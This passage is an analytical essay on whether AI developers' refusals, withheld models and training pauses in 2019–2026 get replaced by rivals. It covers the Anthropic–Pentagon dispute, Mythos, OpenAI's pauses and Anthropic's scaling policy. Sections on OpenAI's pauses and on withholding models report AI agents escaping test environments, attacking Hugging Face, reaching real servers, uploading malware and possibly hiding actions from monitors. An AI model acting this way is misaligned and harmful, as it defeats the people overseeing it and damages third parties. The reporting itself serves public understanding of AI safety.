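| 26 March | San Francisco | Blocked the Section 3252 label and the announcements until it could decide the case |
| 8 April | Washington | Refused to suspend the label under the 2018 act |
| 27 August | San Francisco | Found the Section 3252 label and the government's actions against Anthropic unlawful |
| 25 September | Washington | Upheld the label under the 2018 act by two votes to one |

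In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which violated the company's right to free speech. Officials first argued that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation. They later backed away from this claim, because Anthropic has no access to a model once the military has installed it. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that they could not trust Anthropic.

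The majority in Washington gave the government more latitude, holding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems was a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that the same two judges had stressed at a hearing in May that AI models are unpredictable. Every company's models are unpredictable, so the case for excluding only Anthropic still rested largely on trust.

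On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The San Francisco ruling did not cancel the label that the judges in Washington had upheld.

The courts had limited influence over whether the Pentagon replaced Anthropic. Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier, and her decision did not stop it from lawfully ending its contracts with Anthropic. Courts can protect a company from punishment for refusing to supply something, but the customer can still turn to another supplier.

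### The move to other models

The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude. Before the break, a senior official told Axios that the Pentagon would need an "orderly replacement" if it dropped Anthropic (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). In June, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

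On 10 September Emil Michael, the official who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, said about 90% of the classified work had moved. In Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), he said the Maven work had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of September. On 5 October the BBC reported, in an article republished as Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. That was more than a month after the deadline, according to Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026). The exact day the last system changed over isn't public.

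The armed forces kept using Claude while they prepared the other models. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch if it wanted another supplier. Google had likewise let its Maven contract run to the end. A company that leaves this way avoids endangering soldiers who rely on its product, but it also gives the customer time to replace it without a break in service.

The Pentagon has not published what the move cost. Its contractors had to rebuild prompts and workflows designed for Claude, and the Pentagon tests every new model before approving it for operations. It also lost some freedom to choose the best model for a task. Michael said Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. But he was defending his own decision and offered no measurements.

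Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce as much work as four hours on government systems. The official was complaining about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal for unclassified work, and said they could not build AI agents there or use it inside an email inbox, so the comparison is weak evidence about Claude itself. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that the portal had gained its second and third models only on 31 August.

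The government also found it hard to do without Anthropic in cybersecurity. In April Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model it offered to selected organisations for defending computer systems. Judge Lin cited news reports from around that time that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun to use it. The replacement rate may therefore have been close to 100% for intelligence analysis but lower for work where Anthropic had a clear lead.

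### Disputed accounts of Claude in war

The United States went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's announcement. Ticong's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (2026) cites a CBS News report that Claude was in use during the war. Capital Brief reported that unnamed sources had told The Washington Post that Claude was key to the campaign because it was built into Maven, which was helping to identify and prioritize targets. This would not have broken the ban, since Trump had given the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude.

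These reports don't establish what Claude did in any particular attack. Maven combines many kinds of software and data, and Claude may have been summarising intelligence or doing something closer to choosing targets. Anthropic can't settle the question, because it can't see the military's prompts.

The two sides also disagree about an earlier operation. Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in it, and cited this as a reason for distrust. The government's records don't show whether the executive was worried about ethics, the law or Claude's reliability, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop Claude from being used. Before the Pentagon acted against Anthropic, Amodei told it that the company had no objection.

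Michael also accused Anthropic of demanding a role in approving operations. He later said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic had told the Pentagon it would have to call for permission to make an exception to one of the two limits. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei replied that the limits concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the limits. Still, a commander who urgently needed an exception might have seen little difference between enforcing the limits and controlling operations.

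### Why a determined buyer finds a replacement

In both cases, the buyer's determination helps explain why other suppliers took on nearly all the work that the company turned down. The supply-and-demand formula gives the replacement rate as Es/(Es + Ed), where Es is the elasticity of supply and Ed is the elasticity of demand. A determined buyer has a low Ed. If Es is 1, lowering Ed from 1 to 0.05 raises the replacement rate from 50% to 95%.

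The formula is only a rough guide here, because it assumes a small supplier leaving a large market, and Michael said that the Pentagon had relied on a single model. But the Pentagon had money for the work, and several companies could do it. When a supplier refuses and the money is still available, the buyer looks for another supplier. Under American stem cell policy, by contrast, the government withheld its money, and scientists had to look for another funder.

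A government can also do things that an ordinary customer can't. At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require companies to supply what it needs for national defence. He was therefore claiming both that Anthropic was easy to replace and that he might have to force it to keep working. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The Pentagon apparently still preferred a deal to the trouble of replacing Claude.

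Anthropic would have had more bargaining power if its rivals had insisted on the same limits. The Pentagon would then have had to accept the limits, use weaker models or try to compel a company to supply it. OpenAI's decision to sign largely determined the outcome. The replacement rate was high because rivals chose to accept the work, and Anthropic could not have been certain in advance that they would.

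### Were the successors less careful?

The successors' written terms were looser than Anthropic's. OpenAI and xAI accepted all lawful uses, and Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon agreed to similar language. Google's agreement states that its technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon.

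The successors also agreed to different terms. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, thought OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the military would not use OpenAI's models for certain kinds of mass surveillance. He found no such guarantee in Google's contract, which also requires Google to remove technical safeguards if they block a lawful use. OpenAI has published only part of its contract, so other clauses might weaken the guarantee.

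It is unclear how much these differences matter in practice. Anthropic's limits were only contractual promises, and it had no technical means of enforcing them or checking how the military used Claude. A researcher at Google told Nolan that today's large language models are too big and slow to run on a drone, and was more worried about the precedent for future systems. Anthropic's successors have taken over nearly all the work it was doing, but nobody outside the government can say whether the Pentagon has used their models for the two purposes that Anthropic refused.

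Comparing the successors' terms with Anthropic's old ones shows what the Pentagon gained from the switch, but not whether Anthropic should have given in, because Anthropic could no longer keep its old terms. Suppose the military's ordinary use of AI does 1 unit of harm and the two disputed uses would add another. The total would be 1 unit under Anthropic's limits, if the Pentagon kept to them, and 2 under "any lawful use", whether the model was Claude, ChatGPT or Grok.

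If Anthropic had accepted the new terms, it would have had to give up the care that was supposed to justify its participation. It could then have used the replaceability argument to excuse signing, since the harm would be 2 either way, but not to show that it had a duty to sign. Refusing had at least some chance of making the Pentagon back down, which would have kept the harm at 1.

This calculation leaves out differences between the models. Claude may be more reliable than its replacements, or more likely to refuse a dangerous request, even without limits in the contract. Anthropic's staff might also have noticed problems and warned the Pentagon. Either advantage would create a care gap and give Anthropic a reason to stay. But Michael's remarks suggest that some of the new models work at least as well, and the military's evaluations of them aren't public. A company's general reputation for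 safety would not have been enough evidence to justify staying.

Google's position in 2018 is harder to judge, because the later contracts are mostly secret. Maven has grown from sorting drone footage into a system that helps choose targets, which is roughly what the petitioners feared. If Google had stayed, it might have resisted that change, or its managers might have accepted it for $250 million a year. Its 2026 agreement makes it harder to believe that Google would have resisted.

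### What the refusals changed besides supply

Google's refusal most clearly affected Google itself. For almost seven years, employees could hold the company to its public promise about weapons and surveillance. But the promise didn't bind competitors, and Google could withdraw it without anyone else's consent.

Anthropic's refusal probably affected the terms of at least one rival's military contract. After OpenAI signed its deal, customers boycotted ChatGPT, at least one senior employee resigned, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic". OpenAI then added limits on surveillance like those Anthropic had wanted. Without Anthropic's public stand, fewer people would have known what OpenAI had agreed to, and OpenAI would have had less reason to change it.

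The effect did not last long. Public pressure can make a replacement more careful, but only while people are paying attention, and Google drew much less public criticism when it signed its more permissive agreement about two months later. One of its researchers told Nolan that some colleagues didn't know about the agreement because the company had said so little internally.

The dispute also brought the rules for military AI into public debate. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in Washington supporting Anthropic, as did 149 former judges and a group of retired officers and former service secretaries. By July, Congress was considering a change that would stop the Pentagon from labelling an American company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms. Such a law would make refusing less risky, even if just as many companies were willing to take over the work.

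However, the government's measures against Anthropic showed other companies that refusing could hurt their business. Anthropic told the court in San Francisco that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, and some military contractors cut ties with it within days. According to Nolan, Google could cite the legal and business risks of refusing as a reason to sign its own deal. If Anthropic's treatment frightened other companies into accepting, its refusal may have made it more likely that another company will take the place of the next one that objects.

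Michael also called it a mistake for the Pentagon to have depended on one model, whatever the merits of the dispute, and said that the "number one idea" was now to have several. Having several protects the armed forces if one supplier falls behind. It will also probably make a company that refuses in future quicker and cheaper to replace than Anthropic was.

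## AI developers that withheld models or paused training

When Google and Anthropic turned down military work, they kept selling their models to other customers. At other times, AI developers have withheld a finished model from the public or stopped training the next one. A developer that withholds a model can still use it privately, offer it to chosen customers or release it later. If a developer stops training instead, the new capability doesn't exist until that developer or a rival builds it.

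### GPT-2 and the graduates who copied it

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text in convincing prose. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so at first it published only a version less than a tenth the size of the full model. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, watching for misuse between releases.

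On 20 August OpenAI wrote that several organisations could train a model as large as the full GPT-2, but nobody had released one. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recent graduates of Brown University, released theirs. They put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google gave them for free. They adapted the code of Grover, a model of the same size that researchers in Seattle had trained that spring for about $25,000.

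Gokaslan and Cohen published their whole model at once, so they were less cautious than OpenAI. But they thought the danger was small, and argued that researchers needed such models to learn to detect machine-written text. They also wanted to show that people outside elite laboratories could build one. Gokaslan and Cohen would have had little reason to reproduce the full model if OpenAI had published it in February, so OpenAI's restraint probably led them to do so.

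Withholding GPT-2 also led to some copying. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had reproduced the model and would release it. After talking to OpenAI staff and others, he decided not to, partly because he didn't want to undermine the practice of holding back models that might be dangerous. His version turned out to be weaker than OpenAI's. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, so neither withholding the model nor copying it seems to have had much effect on harm.

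### LaMDA and the first Claude

Google presented LaMDA, a model built for conversation, in May 2021 but did not release it to the public. Its executives worried about false and offensive answers, and later told employees that such mistakes would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two of the engineers behind Google's chatbots, wanted to release the technology. They left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which released a chatbot to the public in September 2022. Two years later a mother sued the company, alleging that the chatbot had contributed to her teenage son's suicide.

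In this case, people from the abstaining company's own staff took its place. A company that holds back a product can lose the people who most want to release it, and they take their skills with them.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. It used the model for safety research and did not release it, partly because it feared setting off a race. On 30 November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which attracted a million users in five days. OpenAI had trained it to refuse harmful requests, but users soon found ways around the refusals, and it often produced false statements that sounded confident.

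Both companies then stopped withholding their models within four months. Anthropic began offering Claude to businesses on 14 March 2023, saying that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. A week later, Google began giving people access to Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, which it had announced in February with an advertisement that contained a factual error.

Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders hurried ChatGPT out after hearing that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If so, OpenAI was reacting to the chatbot's development rather than to Anthropic's decision to withhold it, and the rumour put pressure on OpenAI much as a public release would have done. A release in mid-2022 might have hurried OpenAI even more.

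### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic said in the model's safety report that it was not making the model generally available because of the large increase in capabilities. The programmer Simon Willison agreed in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) that the software industry needed time to prepare. Mythos had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

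Anthropic offered Mythos to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. They included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, along with roughly 40 others that build or maintain critical software, according to Fortune (2026). They could use the model for defensive work and were to share what they learned with the rest of the industry. Anthropic priced it at $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens.

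Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 2 June that the partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, and that about 150 more organisations would join. A week later Anthropic released a public model of the same generation, Claude Fable 5, according to mythos.one, a website about the models. Fable 5 sent high-risk requests to an older model, while trusted partners could use Mythos 5 with some of those safeguards removed. The public therefore waited nine weeks for most of the new capability. Anthropic was still limiting access to the most capable version when it introduced Mythos 5.1, according to the history in its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

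OpenAI caught up with Mythos in cyber ability much sooner than that. On 30 April, Willison (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, and that anyone could already use GPT-5.5. It was the second model, after Mythos, to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company's network, though The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that the network had no active defences. In *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) pointed to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more help from its user.

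Anthropic had reportedly expected a much longer lead. AlgeriaTech's *A Model Too Capable to Ship Openly* reports that Anthropic estimated competing laboratories would take 6 to 18 months to reach a comparable level. If the report is right, Anthropic underestimated how close its rivals were, the opposite of the Allied physicists' mistake.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards, but it was less cautious than Anthropic about who could use the model. The two companies also disagreed about what caution required. In an action plan on cybersecurity, OpenAI predicted that advanced cyber ability would soon spread beyond a few American laboratories, and argued for giving trusted defenders across society wider access to it.

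Withholding Mythos may have done some good even though a rival caught up quickly. Glasswing's partners had 23 days to look for flaws before the institute's finding on GPT-5.5 became public, and they kept looking afterward. But they still had to fix the flaws they found, and users had to install the fixes. The count of 10,000 flaws therefore shows how much work the delay made possible but doesn't measure how many attacks it prevented.

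### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a start-up that hosts AI models, after escaping from a test environment. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced research models from running code or using tools with internet access, then decided case by case which work could safely resume.

On 7 August, OpenAI slowed the development of its next model, Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Tests could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber ability. OpenAI defines this level to include planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

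OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for doing well at tasks. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it did smaller runs to test its safeguards. It said the new security rules had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring also required computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used.

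OpenAI only partially paused Astra's development, and Astra was on sale by 11 September, five weeks after the slowdown.

A fuller pause followed an incident on 20 September. An agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and staff received it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run permanently. It then decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any work in which they used tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

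OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had added enough safeguards (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The pause was unilateral, because the decision to restart did not depend on rivals. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*), so the pause lasted at most 11 days.

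The evidence that the pause improved security comes mostly from OpenAI. Three weeks after the pause ended, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research published a pilot review they had carried out earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not checked the fixes.

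### Did rivals slow down, speed up or take customers?

Rivals appear to have slowed down at about the same time as OpenAI. In August, the technology writer M.G. Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the leading developers seemed to have paused together, though they had no formal agreement. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training, according to 北京商报. It did so after its own models had escaped from test environments, so Anthropic and OpenAI may have slowed down because they had similar accidents, not because one was following the other.

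In late November Anthropic announced a longer delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that the company had put off pre-training its next model, the first main stage of building it, until at least January. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision. OpenAI's September pause may have made the decision easier, but Amodei had called for slower development before that pause began, so he could have influenced OpenAI instead.

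A lawsuit filed in September alleges that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI illegally agreed to slow down, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The allegation isn't evidence of an agreement, but if the companies did agree, their slowdown was coordinated and reveals little about how rivals treat a company that stops alone. At a staff meeting that month, OpenAI's Sam Altman had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, expected that getting competitors to agree would be hard.

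No good public evidence shows that a rival sped up to exploit either pause, but this is only weak evidence that none did, because developers keep their training schedules secret. Rivals also had little time to react to the fuller pause, which OpenAI announced on 25 September and ended six days later. A company would be unlikely to change a training plan that takes months in response to such a short pause.

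There is also no good evidence that OpenAI lost customers. The fuller pause did not interrupt ChatGPT or the services OpenAI sells to software developers. In September, after the partial pause, demand for Astra was so high that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Some of those people may have gone to competitors, but only because OpenAI lacked the computing power to serve them.

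Customers may worry more about future models than about an interruption to the current ones. Julia Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that talk of slowing down had unsettled some start-ups that relied on the two companies. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that Altman accepted that the shift towards safety would have drawbacks but thought it worthwhile. Neither report gives a figure for lost sales.

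### How close the runners-up were

For withheld models, we can roughly measure the time until the public could use something comparable. We count the gaps below from each model's announcement, except for the first Claude, where we count from its training.

| Model held back | Comparable public system | Gap in months | Did its makers reach it independently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Gokaslan and Cohen's copy, August 2019 | 6 | No, they followed OpenAI's published method |
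| LaMDA, May 2021 | Character.AI, September 2022 | 16 | No, former Google engineers built it |
| LaMDA, May 2021 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 18 | Largely |
| First Claude, spring 2022 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 6 to 8 | Largely |
| Mythos Preview (cyber ability), April 2026 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Less than 1 | Largely |

The last gap is the shortest, but these cases don't establish a trend. LaMDA's gap depends on both when other companies could build a chatbot and when they were willing to release one. The start and end dates are also imprecise. Anthropic had built Mythos before announcing it, and GPT-5.5 was on sale before Willison reported the institute's results. OpenAI's pauses aren't in the table because OpenAI gave up time rather than a finished model that a rival could match.

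A short gap shows that a rival was close, but not that it acted because someone else abstained. It may even suggest that the rival didn't. OpenAI could not have built GPT-5.5 from scratch in 23 days, so it must have started before it knew that Anthropic would withhold Mythos. The UK institute also increasingly sees cyber ability as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, which companies pursue anyway. Gokaslan and Cohen, however, took six months, which was long enough to start and finish a project in response to OpenAI's decision.

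OpenAI might have released GPT-5.5 early because Mythos was off the market, or delayed it to add safeguards after seeing Anthropic's warning. To find out, researchers would need to compare OpenAI's release plans from before and after 7 April.

Even if OpenAI changed nothing, GPT-5.5 could have replaced some uses of Mythos. Suppose criminals would have carried out 100 attacks with an unrestricted Mythos. If they carried out 60 of those with GPT-5.5 instead, the replacement rate would be 60%. If GPT-5.5's safeguards stopped all but 10, the rate would be 10%. The runner-up gap would be the same in both cases.

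Judging by AISI's own figures, leads in cyber ability are hard to predict. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber task AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. A developer that bases its decision on an expected lead of a year may therefore have a lead of only a few weeks.

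### Withholding a model and not training one

Keeping a model from the public prevents strangers from misusing it, but the model can still do harm while its developer tests it, a risk that not training it would also remove. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which models had escaped from a partner's misconfigured test environment. One of the models was Mythos 5, which Anthropic had restricted to vetted partners. According to 北京商报, the escaped models reached real servers and uploaded malicious software to a public library of Python code.

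A developer can also use a withheld model to build a better one. To limit this, Anthropic plans to wait 14 days after it trains each model that advances the frontier. Only then would it use the model for research that would make later models more capable. Lotz reports that Amodei called the plan experimental and a small first step towards a speed limit.

Stopping training can also delay safety research. OpenAI's September pause covered both training and the evaluations developers use to look for dangerous behaviour. After the July incident, OpenAI had reduced this problem by moving safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first.

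A decision to withhold a model is also easier to reverse than a decision not to train one. Google and Anthropic could respond to ChatGPT within four months because they had already built LaMDA and Claude. A developer that had not trained a model would have needed longer, so not training gives rivals more time to get ahead if they choose to use it.

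## The 2026 dispute over pausing alone

In 2026, people argued publicly about whether rivals would use that time to get ahead. In a 2023 policy, Anthropic had promised not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did, so it would have to stop if its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic dropped that promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February.

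Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem, in which each party acts in its own interest and all end up worse off. The danger from AI depends on what every developer does, so one company's precautions can't keep it low. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

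Anthropic made the replaceability argument without estimating the replacement rate or the care gap. It said that the situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. Polborn's race model supports part of this reasoning, but it also implies that a cautious company that keeps up with its rivals is no safer than they are. Anthropic's participation reduces the danger only if it can keep up while still being more careful than its rivals.

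The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that can automate the work of a large research team, Anthropic plans to log all its critical development work, have AI search the logs for signs of trouble, and publish reports that at least one outside expert has reviewed. It thinks every frontier developer should also make a strong argument that such AI won't make a catastrophe much more likely, even if a hostile government steals it or the developer's chief executive tries to misuse it. Anthropic said it could not commit to meeting that standard alone.

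### Promises that depend on competitors

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company kept this reasoning. An appendix lists three promises that depend on what competitors do:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and release until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
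| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | To delay until it is at least as safe as they are |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safety measure, which Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" roughly means that AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that automated research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

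The first promise applies when nobody else could soon do the work, so the replacement rate is close to zero for a while. The second applies when the rivals are careful, so there is little or no care gap. Neither covers the disputed situation, in which a rival is close behind and at least one competitor is careless. In April, Anthropic added a note clarifying that it may still pause in that situation. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, but it hasn't promised to.

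The first promise also requires Anthropic to know how far ahead it is, and the company reportedly overestimated its lead by several months with Mythos. Anthropic may therefore rarely have "clear evidence" of a lead, and the evidence it does have may be wrong.

In June, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026), Anthropic said that developers should set up a way to slow down or pause if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage. The company warned again that slowing down alone could backfire if less cautious developers carried on.

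### Amodei's race to the top

By September, Anthropic's chief executive thought a slowdown was necessary. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet.

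He had seen little point in the pauses proposed in 2023, because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are far more informative, so he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In the break-even formula, the delay would lower the harm that AI does when it arrives, whoever builds it.

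Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each company lets a team of outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress.
- The United States and other democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei said the second would need government support, because some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. He also said pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

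In November, Amodei (2026) explained the theory behind Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under this theory, which he calls a "race to the top", Anthropic builds AI carefully, publishes its safety methods and shows that caution can be profitable, and other companies copy it. He asks recruits who accept a job to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He writes that, almost without fail, other companies become much more interested in a practice after a few recruits have mentioned it. If the theory is right, Anthropic's existence makes AI less dangerous.

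Amodei writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He therefore partly gives up the third premise of the replaceability argument, that taking part doesn't speed up the race. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. But he doesn't estimate how much Anthropic has sped up its rivals or how much safer it has made them.

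Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, thinks the bargain is a poor one. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that by racing towards superintelligence in order to lead on safety, Anthropic encourages others to do both. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. He also points out that a company could set an example from second place, and Amodei agrees in a footnote that this works, though less powerfully. That makes it harder to justify leading, because a company just behind the leader might keep much of its influence and speed up the field less.

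The evidence from recruits is also weaker than it looks because, as Mowshowitz notes, candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices. Rivals may therefore overestimate how much those practices matter to applicants. OpenAI's leaders reportedly hurried ChatGPT out after hearing about Anthropic's chatbot, which is some evidence that Anthropic sped up a competitor. To compare Anthropic's effect on rivals' safety practices with its effect on their speed, researchers would need rivals' internal records of why they adopted each practice and brought each release forward.

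### What Anthropic gave up alone

Amodei's November essay came with some unilateral steps by Anthropic. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company would put off training its next model for at least six weeks. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic would also try its 14-day wait before using new models for research.

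In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used the group's model of AI progress to estimate how much delay such steps cause. He found that a six-week delay in training would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought this was a slight underestimate. The effect is small because the company's researchers keep working while training is delayed. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it from now on, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

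Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated that this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of office work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians from a model with very uncertain inputs, but they suggest that Anthropic has so far given up very little. Even if no competitor speeds up in response, that won't show what competitors would do if Anthropic stopped for a year.

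Amodei left the larger steps to governments and to agreement between companies. He proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, the waiting period, and a power to block models whose safeguards had not kept up with their capabilities. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The company's policy does not commit it to stopping alone, although his statement sounds like a promise to do so.

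Amodei has a large stake in the answer. According to Ortutay, Anthropic raised $81 billion in its public offering on 19 November, the largest on record. A slowdown that binds every company would hurt Anthropic much less than one it undertook alone, and a leading company might even gain from a rule that holds back those behind it. This is a reason to want evidence from outside Anthropic for Amodei's claims about rivals, though it doesn't make him wrong about the danger.

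### Alexander's fallback plan

Other people were meanwhile arguing that Anthropic should simply stop. In the autumn Scott Alexander, the blogger who thinks most technologies aren't races, replied to them in a post called *Against SURA*. The letters stand for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his definition, under which supporters of SURA make three demands:

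- AI companies that take the danger seriously must stop, even if they expect the race to continue without them.
- Employees who take it seriously should quit, even if they work on safety and think their company is better than its competitors.
- Countries that take it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect others, such as China, to carry on.

Alexander prefers a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A. But he thinks it probably won't happen, so people should also prepare for Plan C, his name for everything else. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Under this plan, the careful companies race to widen their lead. When AI is about to become extremely dangerous, they agree to pause among themselves and use the time to make one AI as safe as possible. They release it just before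 the careless companies catch up.

If the careful companies stopped now, they would have no lead left to use later. Alexander therefore thinks SURA sacrifices the fallback for a small chance of the best outcome. Mowshowitz reports that Alexander also thinks SURA would make a worldwide pause less likely.

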